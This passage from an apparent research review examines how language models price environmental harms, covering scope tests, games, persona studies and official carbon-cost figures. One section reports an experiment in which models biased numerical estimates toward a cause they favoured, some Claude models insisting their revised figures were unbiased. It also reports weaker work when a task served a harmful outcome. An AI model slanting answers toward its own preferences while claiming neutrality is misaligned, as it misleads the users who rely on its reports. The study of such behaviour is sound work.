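Other tests of models' sensitivity to scope don't involve paying. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) checks whether a model's utility ranking scores saving more people or animals of the same kind higher. It uses a rank correlation, which can be perfect even if saving a thousand animals scores only slightly above saving one. The benchmark in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) grades written answers on whether they treat harm to many animals as more important than harm to fewer. Neither test can show whether an assistant that pays $4 to avoid 10 kg of emissions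 would pay $8 to avoid 20 kg.

### What a good fit leaves open

A formula can closely fit a model's choices in one prompt layout without showing that the price would be the same in another. Buchanan and Foster's formula explained 89% of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's scores when the prompt described the portfolios in full sentences. It explained 89% again when they switched to a compact layout, but β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015. In the earlier example of doubling the standard deviation, the extra return the model required would drop from about 3 percentage points to about 0.05.

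Passing the consistency tests doesn't determine the price either. Sonnet 5 and Terra both passed the tests of price, scope and income, yet Terra valued the same local clean-up 40% more highly than Sonnet 5 did. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass by using a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of the household's income with a discount for distance. A model using that rule would respond correctly to the tax without considering the state of the river.

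How serious a failed test is depends on what failed. If a model votes yes at every tax, researchers can't infer a price from its votes. When Alexander and Kling asked Haiku 4.5 directly for the highest tax worth paying, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650, which is inconsistent with voting yes at $3,000.

Other failures affect only some of a model's choices. GPT-4o voted to clean up the household's own watershed at almost any tax, but it responded normally to the tax when the watershed was distant, and valued that cleanup at $936 a year. The first result is no reason to discard the $936 estimate. Likewise, a model could still price carbon consistently even if its valuation of ecosystems jumps when Kunkel and colleagues ask in trillions instead of billions.

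Even a real contradiction may affect only some decisions. The assistant whose chained prices disagreed accepted 0.4 minutes of delay per kilogram by one route and 1 minute by the other. At $0.50 a minute, those delays correspond to carbon prices of $200 and $500 a tonne. Under either price, it should pay a surcharge equivalent to $50 a tonne and refuse one equivalent to $1,000, but we can't predict from these prices whether it would pay $300.

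## Do the prices hold when the wording or the task changes?

The prices usually don't hold. A new wording or task can change them several-fold, although the order of a model's priorities is more stable. GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives shrank once both options stated who would die. The hotel prices that Reusens and colleagues measured changed with the description of the traveller. In the farm game by Brazilek and colleagues, four bullet points about driving a tractor changed how many animals two of the models ran over.

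The stated reason for a purchase also affects which option models choose. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium option when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure rather than a practical matter. Describing it as a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate by 248%, while paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36%. The premium in these choices buys something for the user, so it isn't an externality price. But cleaner flights often cost more too, so a carbon price inferred from honeymoon bookings could be well above one inferred from business trips.

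### Letting the model decline to choose

Most of these experiments force the model to pick A or B. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the model can also answer that the options are equal or that it depends. They showed 24 models pairs of values from a list of 16, such as privacy and truthfulness, and ranked the values by how often the models chose each one. They then ranked the same values by the models' decisions in 3,000 dilemmas and compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

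When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, the correlation between its stated ranking of values and its choices in dilemmas was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to rank two values in the abstract but still had to decide every dilemma. Other models' correlations also rose markedly. On the abstract questions, every model gave a neutral answer at least 48% of the time, and some gave only neutral answers. Forcing an answer had apparently filled the stated rankings with weak preferences that predicted little about choices in the dilemmas.

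The agreement disappeared when the models could also decline to decide the dilemmas, and for many of them the correlation fell to around zero or below. Some versions of Mistral 3 8B were neutral in nearly all the dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues drop neutral answers before ranking the values, so the ranking for those versions rested on very few decisions. More capable models agreed with themselves more (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), but only in the format where they could be neutral about the abstract questions and had to decide the dilemmas.

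Neutral answers help show how precisely a model's price can be pinned down. Suppose an assistant accepts every surcharge up to 30 cents to avoid 2 kg of carbon dioxide, refuses every surcharge of 70 cents or more, and answers "it depends" in between. Its price is somewhere between $150 and $350 a tonne. A forced choice would reduce this range to a single figure, such as $250, that looks more precise than the model's preferences are. Forced choices are still useful, because an assistant that has to book a flight must eventually pick one, but they don't let the assistant ask the user first, as it could in practice.

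Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring models' decisions closer to their stated rankings by putting each model's ranking into its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. This improved the match for a few small models but worsened it for many others, including all the Claude models. The researchers cite earlier work in which such prompts helped much more with three values than with six. An instruction about a single trade-off, such as a maximum price for carbon, may therefore work better than a list of 16 priorities.

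### Putting questions and games on one scale

Rankings of values contain no amounts, so they can't show whether a price has changed. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated amounts in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave the same models a set of one-off choices and three games, then described the behaviour in both with one formula:

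value = M × [(1 − s) × own payoff + s × partner's payoff] − Q × payoff gap + E × environmental outcome

M is the weight on money, which the study counts in tokens. The share s is the part of that weight that goes to the partner's payoff, so s = 0 puts all of it on the player's own tokens and s = 0.5 splits it equally between the two players. Q is the weight on inequality, and it is negative when a player's choices favor a large gap. E is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of M, Q and E add up to 1.

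Dividing E by M gives an exchange rate, the number of tokens that one environmental unit is worth. If M is 0.6 and E is 0.3, a player would give up at most half a token for one unit, if nobody else's payoff changes. The weights can be misleading because they can't go above 1, while the exchange rate has no upper limit. With no weight on inequality, raising E from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the rate from 1 token to 1.5, but raising E from 0.89 to 0.99 raises the rate from about 8 tokens to 99.

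The one-off choices came from fifteen instruments, ten of them established tests from research on people and five new. In some, the model divides tokens between itself and another person. In others, it chooses between keeping tokens and sending them to an environmental organisation. Two instruments use tokens to retire European Union emission permits, which stops anyone from using those permits to pollute. In one of these, the model chooses ten times between keeping a varying number of tokens and spending 10 tokens on permits.

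The permit choices are the closest this study comes to a carbon price. If a model is indifferent between keeping 5 tokens and retiring 10 tokens' worth of permits, it values the permits at half of what they cost. At the average 2025 permit price of about €73 a tonne, the model would value a tonne at about €37, regardless of what a token is worth. But Abels and colleagues combine these choices with the other instruments, so their environmental weight is an average over several causes.

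### Three ways to share a resource

In each game, the model and a scripted partner receive 10 tokens a round for one to five rounds. Each chooses a number from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the partner's rule and the effect of each choice on the environment, but the environmental outcome never adds to anyone's earnings.

- **Public goods game:** The number is a contribution. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the player who gives it, but also pays the partner, so the two together usually gain.
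- **Collective-risk dilemma:** The players contribute towards a threshold. If they miss it, they may lose some or all of the tokens they kept that round, and the environment may suffer too.
- **Common-pool resource dilemma:** The number is the effort put into harvesting a shared stock. Too much effort lowers the return for both players and can make the stock collapse.

Each round works like a price offer. Suppose contributing a token in the public goods game returns 0.7 tokens to the model and improves the environment by 0.5 units. The model gives up 0.3 tokens for half a unit, so a player that cares only about its own money and the environment should contribute if it values a unit at more than 0.6 tokens. A player that also cares about its partner might contribute even if it values the environment less than that. To tell the two motives apart, Abels and colleagues included scenarios in which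 contributing harms the environment.

A low contribution doesn't necessarily show a lack of concern either, because the model may have failed to think ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate five features of the model's decision-making along with its preferences: how reliably it picks the option it values most, how heavily it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it answers at random. Including these features improved predictions of choices that were left out of the fitting. It also reduces the risk of mistaking poor planning for selfishness, but they acknowledge that different mixes of the two could explain the same data.

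### Greener in questions than in games

The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, all open-weight. With no instructions about what to value, they appeared much less concerned about the environment and their partner in the games than in the one-off choices:

| | Share of the money weight on the partner | Environmental weight |
|---|---|---|
| One-off choices | about half | high for all three |
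| Public goods game | near zero | near zero for Muse and Qwen, somewhat higher for Gemma |
| Collective-risk dilemma | near zero | higher than in the common-pool game |
| Common-pool resource dilemma | near zero | near zero for all three |

The weight on the environment was lower in every game than in the one-off choices. The weight on inequality was close to zero throughout, so most of the weight lost from the environment had moved to the model's own payoff.

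Different weights can still lead to the same action, so Abels and colleagues checked whether the difference affected behaviour. They used the weights from the one-off choices to predict the last round of each game. All three models earned more for themselves in all three games than those weights predicted. Environmental outcomes were often worse than predicted, though this varied by model and game. Trouble with planning several rounds ahead can't fully explain the gap, because the last round has no future rounds to plan for.

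Different units may explain part of the environmental gap. In the one-off choices, an environmental unit is a token that goes to a cause or to permits. In the games, it is an experimental unit with no physical meaning, scaled so that the possible environmental outcomes span a range comparable to that of the possible earnings. A model could reasonably put more weight on a cancelled permit than on a point on an undefined scale. But the units can't explain the drop in weight on the partner's payoff, because that payoff is in tokens in both settings.

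For the same reason, the game weights can't be converted into dollars per tonne. A rate of half a token per unit would imply a carbon price a thousand times higher if the unit were a kilogram than if it were a tonne, and the games don't specify which it is. The tokens are also the model's own rather than a user's money.

In the common-pool game, restraint can also raise a player's own earnings, because too much harvesting lowers the return on effort. A model may therefore protect the stock even if it has no concern for the environment.

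### What the personas recovered

Abels and colleagues repeated everything with 24 personas, each a short description of what the model should care about. One persona cares only about its own payoff, and another cares strongly about both its own payoff and the environment. All but one of the descriptions were written to produce a particular set of weights, so the personas can also be used to check the instruments. A good instrument should recover roughly the intended weights.

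The estimates broadly followed the intended weights, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the one-off choices. Extreme instructions worked best. In the games, personas meant to put none of the money weight on their partner averaged 0.05, and those meant to put all of it there averaged 0.93. Finer differences mostly disappeared, and personas with intended money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 came out at 0.47 and 0.48 in the games.

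The persona that cares only about the environment shows how badly an exchange rate can travel. Its intended rate is infinite, because it places no value on money. The last column below assumes that all the weight not on the environment is on money:

| Setting | Average environmental weight | Implied tokens per unit |
|---|---|---|
| One-off choices | 0.945 | 17 |
| Public goods game | 0.879 | 7 |
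| Collective-risk dilemma | 0.985 | 66 |
| Common-pool resource dilemma | 0.423 | 0.7 |

The same instruction gives rates that differ about 90-fold between two games. The low figure for the common-pool game also weakens one of the main results. A model told to care only about the environment gets a weight of 0.42 there, so the game probably understates environmental concern or gives the model little chance to act on it. The near-zero weights for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game are better evidence, because that game recovered most of the intended weight.

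Estimates from the one-off choices erred in the other direction. Among personas meant to give the environment no weight, the average estimate was 0.21 in the one-off choices and 0.03 in the games. None of these personas' descriptions mentioned the environment, so the models may have given their usual answers when a question raised the subject. A deployed assistant is often in the same position, because its instructions describe a job without mentioning the environment.

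### From one game to another

Results from the games were more consistent with one another than with results from the one-off choices. Abels and colleagues took the weights and decision habits they had estimated in one game and used them, unchanged, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with ones that assumed a perfect player with the persona's intended weights. The transferred estimates usually predicted the right action at least as often, even though they did not use the persona's instructions. They did slightly worse for Qwen in the common-pool game, and for Muse in the public goods game when the estimates came from its common-pool choices. Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma best predicted choices in both of the other games, possibly because that game has features of each.

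This is the study's most encouraging result for inferring preferences from behaviour, but it is less encouraging for prices. The correlations between games compare personas, so they can be high if the same personas are greener in every game, even when the prices change from game to game. An assistant that ranks above another on carbon in both flights and deliveries might still pay $300 a tonne for flights and $30 for deliveries.

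The experiment also used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona, and the partners were always scripts with disclosed rules. The transfer results therefore don't show that the weights would stay the same if the prompt were reworded.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Choosing between two outcomes is only one way a model can act on a preference. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models write better when good writing would bring about an outcome they rank highly.

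They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to build utility rankings for seven models. The ranked outcomes were policies and lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. Each ranking predicted at least 89% of the choices that weren't used to fit it. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 ranked a $2 trillion Green New Deal above every other policy.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the two entries without seeing the outcomes.

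| What the prompts compared | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to work hard against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit from the high-ranked outcome. These rates leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-ranked outcomes. The judges could evidently recognise better work, because a direct plea for effort improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations. Larger differences in utility didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before writing their essays. The models did no better work when the stake was saving 1,000 human lives than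 when nothing was at stake.

The harmful outcomes did make entries worse on average than those with no stated outcome, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals before the judging. They had chosen causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. If a harmful side effect of an ordinary task also lowers quality, the user could get poorer work without ever seeing a surcharge.

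Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking doesn't show that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. This is a reason to doubt that the rankings describe goals, but it is weaker evidence against prices, because the models never had to choose between the two outcomes or give anything up to write well. A model could ignore a sponsor's promise while writing an essay and still pay $10 more for a cleaner flight when it sees both fares.

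The competition may also have seemed artificial. In a LessWrong discussion titled *do llms have desires*, a commenter noted that it is hard to put human lives at stake in an essay task and keep it realistic. One of the researchers agreed, but added that a more explicit prompt would also reveal what the experimenters wanted. Tests of externality prices have the same problem because they have to mention the harm.

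### When preferences do affect behaviour

In other experiments, stated preferences carried over when the model had more direct control of the outcome. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error. The models made more attempts for recipients they had said they liked. The correlation between liking and the number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test was exploratory, and a model might also give up sooner on a recipient that looks suspicious, but it shows that effort can vary with a preference in at least one task.

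Preferences also affected what models told users. In another experiment, the user asked how many spots there are on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates moved to some degree towards the good cause. Claude models often revised their figure until it landed on the right side, while insisting that it was unbiased. Betley and colleagues didn't test travel advice, but an assistant might similarly understate the delay on a cleaner flight, which would harm the user in a way that wouldn't show up in any surcharge.

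*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Booking a flight is more like giving donation advice than like writing an essay, because the assistant selects the outcome. The essay results are therefore a poor reason to expect a carbon price of zero.

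### What would a deployed assistant do?

The gap between the one-off choices and the games has at least two plausible explanations, with different implications for an assistant that books travel.

The questions may overstate the model's concern for the environment. An offer to retire emission permits is obviously about the environment, so the model may answer as people would expect an environmentally responsible person to. A request for a flight to Los Angeles doesn't bring the subject up. If this explanation is right, the carbon price implied by the model's choices as an assistant should be well below the one implied by its answers, and possibly close to zero when nobody mentions emissions.

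Alternatively, the games may encourage selfish play. Tokens, rounds and a partner with a fixed strategy resemble textbook exercises in which the right answer is to maximise your own payoff. A booking doesn't look like such an exercise, so the assistant's price should be closer to the price from the questions.

The evidence so far slightly favours the view that the questions overstate concern. The personas whose descriptions left out the environment still appeared to care about it in the questions, but hardly at all in the games. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, agents operating real interfaces without instructions about values also consistently chose cheaper products, and cited discounts and deals in their reasoning.

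A game doesn't always make models selfish, either. Abels and colleagues described their games as contributions to a community, which should, if anything, encourage sharing. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, most models shared about equally, but one of them stopped sharing when the game was presented as a currency trade. If commercial language caused that change, a flight booking may have the same effect, with the user's money taking the place of the model's own payoff.

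The number of considerations could also affect the prices. Many of the one-off questions set a single good cause against the model's tokens, while the games combine the environment, two players' earnings and the gap between those earnings. Abels and colleagues suggest varying the number of objectives separately from the way the prompt presents them. A booking with a fare, a journey time and an emissions figure is closer to the games in its number of considerations, but it is a single decision with no partner to anticipate.

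A researcher could separate the explanations by offering the same model the same trade, such as $4 to avoid 40 kg of carbon dioxide, in a donation question, a round of a public goods game and a flight booking, and varying the dollar amount in each. If the model put the same price on carbon in the booking as in the game, donation questions would overstate what it pays as an assistant. If the price in the booking instead matched the one in the donation question, the game would be the misleading test. Using kilograms and a user's dollars in all three would also give a price per tonne for each version.

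## How do the prices compare with public estimates?

Most carbon prices that models state are below the main official estimates of climate damage and closer to the price of a European emission permit. The prices implied by models' choices are too imprecise to compare with either, because the flight experiment tested no surcharge below $500 a tonne. Even a stated price that closely matched an official estimate would be weak evidence by itself of how the model makes decisions, because a model can repeat a figure without using it.

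### Three prices for one tonne

Public estimates of the price of a tonne of carbon dioxide measure at least three different things. A damage estimate, such as the social cost of carbon, adds up the harm one more tonne does to everyone it affects. A permit price is what companies pay for the right to emit a tonne under a legal cap, so it depends on how tight the cap is and how cheaply they can cut emissions. Willingness to pay is what people will pay to prevent a tonne from being emitted.

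These prices can differ widely without any of them being wrong. Suppose a tonne of emissions does $260 of damage, a loose cap lets permits sell for $20, and the average traveller would pay $5 to prevent that damage. A model with a price of $20 would match the permit price, but it would count only a thirteenth of the damage and be willing to spend four times as much as the traveller. We should compare an assistant's price with the damage to judge whether it takes the harm fully into account, and with the user's own willingness to pay to judge whether it spends money as the user would.

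### What an extra tonne costs the world

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) lists effects on farming, energy costs and property damage from natural disasters among the harms these estimates cover. The US figures researchers use most often come from EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), which went through public comment and outside peer review. Its central value for carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 was $190 a tonne. EPA (2024) said this was more than three times the previous federal figure of $51 and still left out many kinds of climate damage.

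The $190 figure is in 2020 dollars, applies to 2020 emissions and uses a 2% discount rate, but people often quote it without these conditions. The discount rate is how much the calculation shrinks future harm for each year of delay. At a constant 2%, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today. At 1.5% it counts as $226, at 3% as $52 and at 7% as about $1. Much of the damage from a tonne emitted now comes decades later, so the choice of rate can matter more than the climate science.

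The year of emission matters too, because a later tonne adds to a warmer world with a larger economy to damage. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* gives $210 for 2025 and $230 for 2030 at the same 2% rate. The table below converts the main figures into today's money, assuming that US prices have risen by a quarter since 2020 and that a euro is worth $1.15:

| Public figure | As published, per tonne | Today's dollars, roughly |
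|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2025 emissions, 2.5% discount rate | $130 (2020 dollars) | $160 |
| EPA, 2025 emissions, 2% discount rate | $210 (2020 dollars) | $260 |
| EPA, 2025 emissions, 1.5% discount rate | $360 (2020 dollars) | $450 |
| German Environment Agency, 2024, 1% time preference | €300 | $345 |
| EU permits, average auction price in 2025 | €73.43 | $84 |

The German 1% isn't directly comparable with the American percentages because it is a rate of time preference, which discounts people's wellbeing merely because it comes later. EPA's rates discount money, and a rate for money usually also reflects the expectation that people will be richer and so value an extra dollar less. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year and a dollar's value to someone is inversely proportional to their income, a 1% rate of time preference is equivalent to a discount rate of about 2.5% on money.

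### The US government's changing price

The US government no longer endorses any of these figures. Its official price has changed with almost every administration:

| Year | Price per tonne | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $50 | 2030 emissions, 2.5% discount rate, 2007 dollars |
| 2019 | $1 to $8 | damage within the US only, 7% and 3% discount rates, 2016 dollars |
| 2021 | $89 | 2030 emissions, 2.5% discount rate, 2020 dollars |
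| 2023 | $140 to $380 | 2030 emissions, 2.5% to 1.5% discount rates, 2020 dollars |
| 2025 | none | no uniform federal estimate |

The 2019 figures are so low mainly because they use higher discount rates and exclude harm outside the United States. Neither choice was based on new findings about the climate. The definition of an externality used here includes harm to people abroad, so the global figures are the relevant ones for judging an assistant.

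In January 2025, Executive Order 14154 disbanded the group of agencies that had maintained the federal estimates and withdrew its work. That May, the memo *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as their governing statutes plainly require. Clark expected them to need a monetary estimate in "few to none" of their decisions. Even when federal appeals court rulings lead an agency to count its emissions, the memo says the agency should not convert them into dollars.

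Clark argues that the uncertainty is too great, and that comparing speculative dollar figures with firmer costs would mislead the public. He lists future economic growth, population, technology and the discount rate among the uncertainties. These are real difficulties, and the published ranges partly reflect them. He also lists whether greenhouse gases are changing the climate at all, which is not in serious scientific doubt.

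Leaving the damage out of a calculation has the same effect as pricing it at zero. In February 2026, EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, along with its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Its analysis of the repeal left out the cost of the extra emissions, arguing that the resulting temperature change would be smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. An assistant could use the same argument to ignore the emissions from any flight it books. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (August 2026) responds that small changes add up across many decisions, so analysts should count each one and state the uncertainty.

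EPA claimed the repeal would leave Americans better off by as much as $1 trillion over 25 years. Resources for the Future, a US research organisation, estimated that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles alone would cost at least $700 billion. The price of carbon explains only part of that gap. EPA also left out drivers' fuel savings after the first two and a half years.

### What a permit price measures

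Carbon permit prices can change much faster than the harm they are meant to limit. *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving*, by the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, reports that the average price was 13% higher in 2025 than in 2024. Prices then fell 29% over three months in early 2026. ESMA links the fall to changing expectations about EU climate rules, energy costs and wider market conditions. According to EnergyMarketPrice (2026), a market news service, permits traded above €90 at the start of the year before political interventions brought the price down.

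The permit price fell 29% in those three months because traders expected different rules. An assistant that followed it would have become much less willing to pay for a cleaner flight, even though the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide had not fallen by that much.

The cap also affects what a cleaner purchase achieves. Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, point out that total emissions are fixed while a cap is binding, so an extra purchase of a polluting good raises the permit price without raising emissions. Likewise, choosing a cleaner flight under a binding cap doesn't lower total emissions, because somebody else can use the permits the airline no longer needs. Airlines need EU permits for flights within Europe, but not for flights from New York to Los Angeles. An assistant that chooses only by results could therefore reasonably pay nothing extra for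 the cleaner of two flights from Paris to Rome and still pay $260 a tonne on the American route.

This reasoning assumes that regulators don't tighten the cap when demand falls. It also applies only to choosing the cleaner product, not to retiring permits.

### How much of the damage would a moral buyer count?

People may be willing to pay far less than the damage, even if they know the damage estimate and care about the harm. Fosgerau and Weibull give each consumer a degree of morality, κ (kappa), between 0 and 1. A consumer with κ = 0 considers only her own costs and benefits, while one with κ = 1 asks what would happen if everyone followed her rule. Someone with κ = 0.25 imagines a quarter of other people following it.

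In a large population, such a consumer counts a share κ of the damage as a reason not to buy. If a tonne does $260 of damage and κ is 0.25, she will pay up to $65 to avoid it. The amount falls if the price she pays already includes a carbon tax and she knows that the government returns the revenue to the public:

most she would pay = κ × (damage − tax)

With a tax of $84 a tonne, that comes to 0.25 × $176, or $44. With a tax equal to the full damage, she pays nothing extra, however moral she is, because the public gets back in revenue exactly what it loses in damage. A consumer who doesn't know about the refund would still pay $65. This is plausible, since Fosgerau and Weibull cite survey evidence that many people in Canada and Switzerland were unaware of the carbon-tax rebates they received.

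What people pay in an experiment therefore depends on their morality, their beliefs about the damage and their knowledge of existing policy. An assistant's price is hard to interpret for the same reason. A price of $44 could come from an assistant that counts a quarter of the damage left after the tax, or from one that doesn't account for the tax and counts about a sixth of the total damage.

The model also implies that concern about damage cannot lead a consumer to pay more than she believes the damage to be. Even with κ = 1, a consumer who believes the damage is $260 a tonne would pay at most $260 a tonne. In the flight experiment, where no money changed hands, 28% of the American crowdworkers chose the cleanest flight at $500 or $1,000 a tonne. They may have believed the damage was much higher, valued choosing a green option for its own sake, or not worked out the price per tonne.

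### Model prices beside the public figures

The table lists the model prices with the closest public counterparts. Kunkel and colleagues got the prices in the first carbon row and the nitrogen row by asking models directly. The other model prices are inferred from models' choices.

| What the models priced | Model price | Type of evidence | Nearest public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, most of 31 models | €50 to €200 a tonne | stated price | damage of about $260 (EPA) or €300 (Germany); permits at €73 |
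| Carbon dioxide, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 2 70B | below $500 a tonne | upper bound | the same |
| Carbon dioxide, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | usually below $500 a tonne | upper bound | the same |
| Carbon dioxide, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | unclear; about half chose the cleanest flight at $500 or $1,000 | choices, but no usable price | the same |
| Nitrogen | a few euros to thousands of euros a tonne | stated price | damage of about €107,000 (Germany) |
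| Cleaner water in the household's own watershed, Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 a year | choice-based estimate | $316 from people in a survey |
| The same, GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 a year | choice-based estimate | $316 from people in a survey |
| An hour of a user's waiting, six models | €0.20 to €11.09 | choice-based estimate of a user cost | a third of the wage (EPA, recreational travel) |
| An animal on the farm, GPT-5.6 Terra | more than 8 units of fuel | lower bound | none |

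The upper bounds are compatible with every public carbon figure in the table. The stated prices are precise enough to compare with those figures, but they are hypothetical, since nobody paid them.

The water survey allows the closest comparison between models and people, because both answered a question about the same kind of clean-up at a range of taxes. Sonnet 5's figure is 3.7 times the human one, and Terra's is 5.1 times. This suggests that a family following the models' advice would vote for clean-ups that similar families turned down. It doesn't show that the models are wrong about the value of clean water, since the human figure also comes from a survey.

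No comparison is possible for the farm animals, because the game doesn't specify how much fuel is in a unit. If a unit were a litre costing $1, Terra's lower bound would be $8 an animal, and if it were a tenth of a litre, the bound would be 80 cents. Even with a dollar figure, there would be little to compare it with, because the market price of a pig measures what its owner would lose and a wild opossum has no market price.

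### Matching an official figure by accident or from memory

The US government alone has used values from $1 to $380 per metric ton of carbon dioxide since 2010, so nearly any plausible answer from a model will be close to an official figure. A researcher who looks for a benchmark after seeing the answer will usually find one that matches. The comparison is more informative if the researcher fixes the currency, price year, emission year and discount rate beforehand.

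Memory is the most likely source of many of the stated prices. Kunkel and colleagues told the models to answer "according to the best information available", which suits a factual question but also encourages the models to recall a published number. Most models evidently didn't recall the German agency's €300 figure, even though the researchers asked in German on behalf of a user in Germany.

An unusual figure is better evidence of recall than a round one. A model could arrive at €100 for carbon dioxide in many ways, including by guessing, but there are few ways to arrive at roughly €107,000 for a tonne of nitrogen. The five models whose nitrogen answers came closest to the agency's figure are therefore the most likely to have learned it from their training text, although they could also have worked out a similar estimate from related facts.

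A recalled figure can also be out of date. A model that answers $190 is giving the damage from a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars. For a tonne emitted in 2026, the same method gives about $214 in 2020 dollars, or roughly $270 in today's money, so $190 is now almost 30% too low. Asking for the values in 2020, 2025 and 2030 would help show whether the model can reproduce the whole schedule or only the headline number. These questions only test recall, so even perfect answers wouldn't show which flight the model would book.

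### Testing a model before the answer exists

Researchers can rule out simple recall by asking a model for a value that nobody has published yet. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) did this in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They showed 2,907 Americans pairs of short life stories, which varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other details, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then answered the same 29,748 questions before the human results were published, so it couldn't have memorised the estimates.

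The researchers calculated how much income people and the model would trade for a longer life or an easier job, using the same division of weights as in a discrete choice model. Their published coefficients imply these differences from the human values:

| | Value of a longer life | Value of avoiding hardship at work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 answering with one letter | 45% higher | 31% lower |
| GPT-5.4 reasoning first | 127% higher | 75% higher |

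The one-letter answers did not differ significantly from people's on either measure, although the margins of error are wide. Reasoning made the model better at predicting which story a person would choose but worse at reproducing people's trade-offs between income and years of life. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the model focus on the most striking features of a story, while these trade-offs may depend more on intuition.

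For carbon, the same approach would mean measuring people's willingness to pay in a new field experiment and testing the models before publishing the results. A close match would be evidence that a model can estimate what people would pay. It wouldn't establish what the model pays when it acts for them, because GPT-5.4's task was to choose as a person would. A model that estimates the population average well may also estimate poorly for a single user. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, family situation and answers to questions about their attitudes, it didn't match people's preferences meaningfully better.

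Even when one study is kept out of the training data, the data still includes a great deal of related text about wages, illness and early death. Abdel Haq and colleagues think that text is the likely source of the match. Their design rules out copying the answer, but the model could still infer it from such text.

### Does the model use the price it states?

The direct test is to ask a model for a price and then see whether the same model acts on it. Suppose it says that a tonne of carbon dioxide does €150 of damage. Avoiding 40 kg then prevents €6 of damage, so a researcher could offer it a cleaner flight at surcharges from €1 to €30:

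| Surcharge at which the model switches | Implied price per tonne | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| below €1 | below €25 | the stated price has little effect on bookings |
| €6 | €150 | the bookings match the stated price |
| €20 | €500 | something other than the stated damage is at work |

Switching at €6 is encouraging but could be a coincidence, so the researcher should also change the damage figure. If the prompt says that a tonne does €50 of damage, the switching point should fall to €2, and at €450 it should rise to €18. A model that still switches at €6 isn't using the figure in the prompt.

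Using an invented pollutant would prevent the model from relying on a remembered official estimate. The prompt could describe a fictional coolant that does €3 of damage per gram released, then offer a delivery that releases 2 grams less. The damage avoided is again €6. If the model applies the stated damage to the coolant but ignores its own figure for carbon, the problem is specific to carbon. For example, the model may assume that fares already include a carbon charge.

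A model can show this mismatch without contradicting itself. It may put the damage from a tonne of emissions at €150 but also work on the principle that it has no right to spend a user's money preventing that damage. As a control, researchers can ask it to choose the flight with the lowest total of fare and climate damage. A model that chooses correctly can do the arithmetic, so if it ignores the damage in an ordinary booking, the reason is probably how it interprets its job. Asking how much the user *should* pay for the cleaner flight would test that explanation directly.

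Researchers should run the test both with and without reasoning. A model that reasons can recall EPA's figure of $190 per tonne, multiply it by 0.04 tonnes, and decline a $20 surcharge because the damage is only $7.60. A model that has to answer immediately with a single letter has less opportunity to use the figure. The stated price could therefore predict a reasoning assistant's bookings fairly well, but hardly predict the bookings of one that answers immediately.

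No published study appears to have run both halves of this test on the same models. Comparing the carbon prices that models stated in 2026 with the flights that older models chose in 2024 can't replace such a study, because any difference could come from the change of model.

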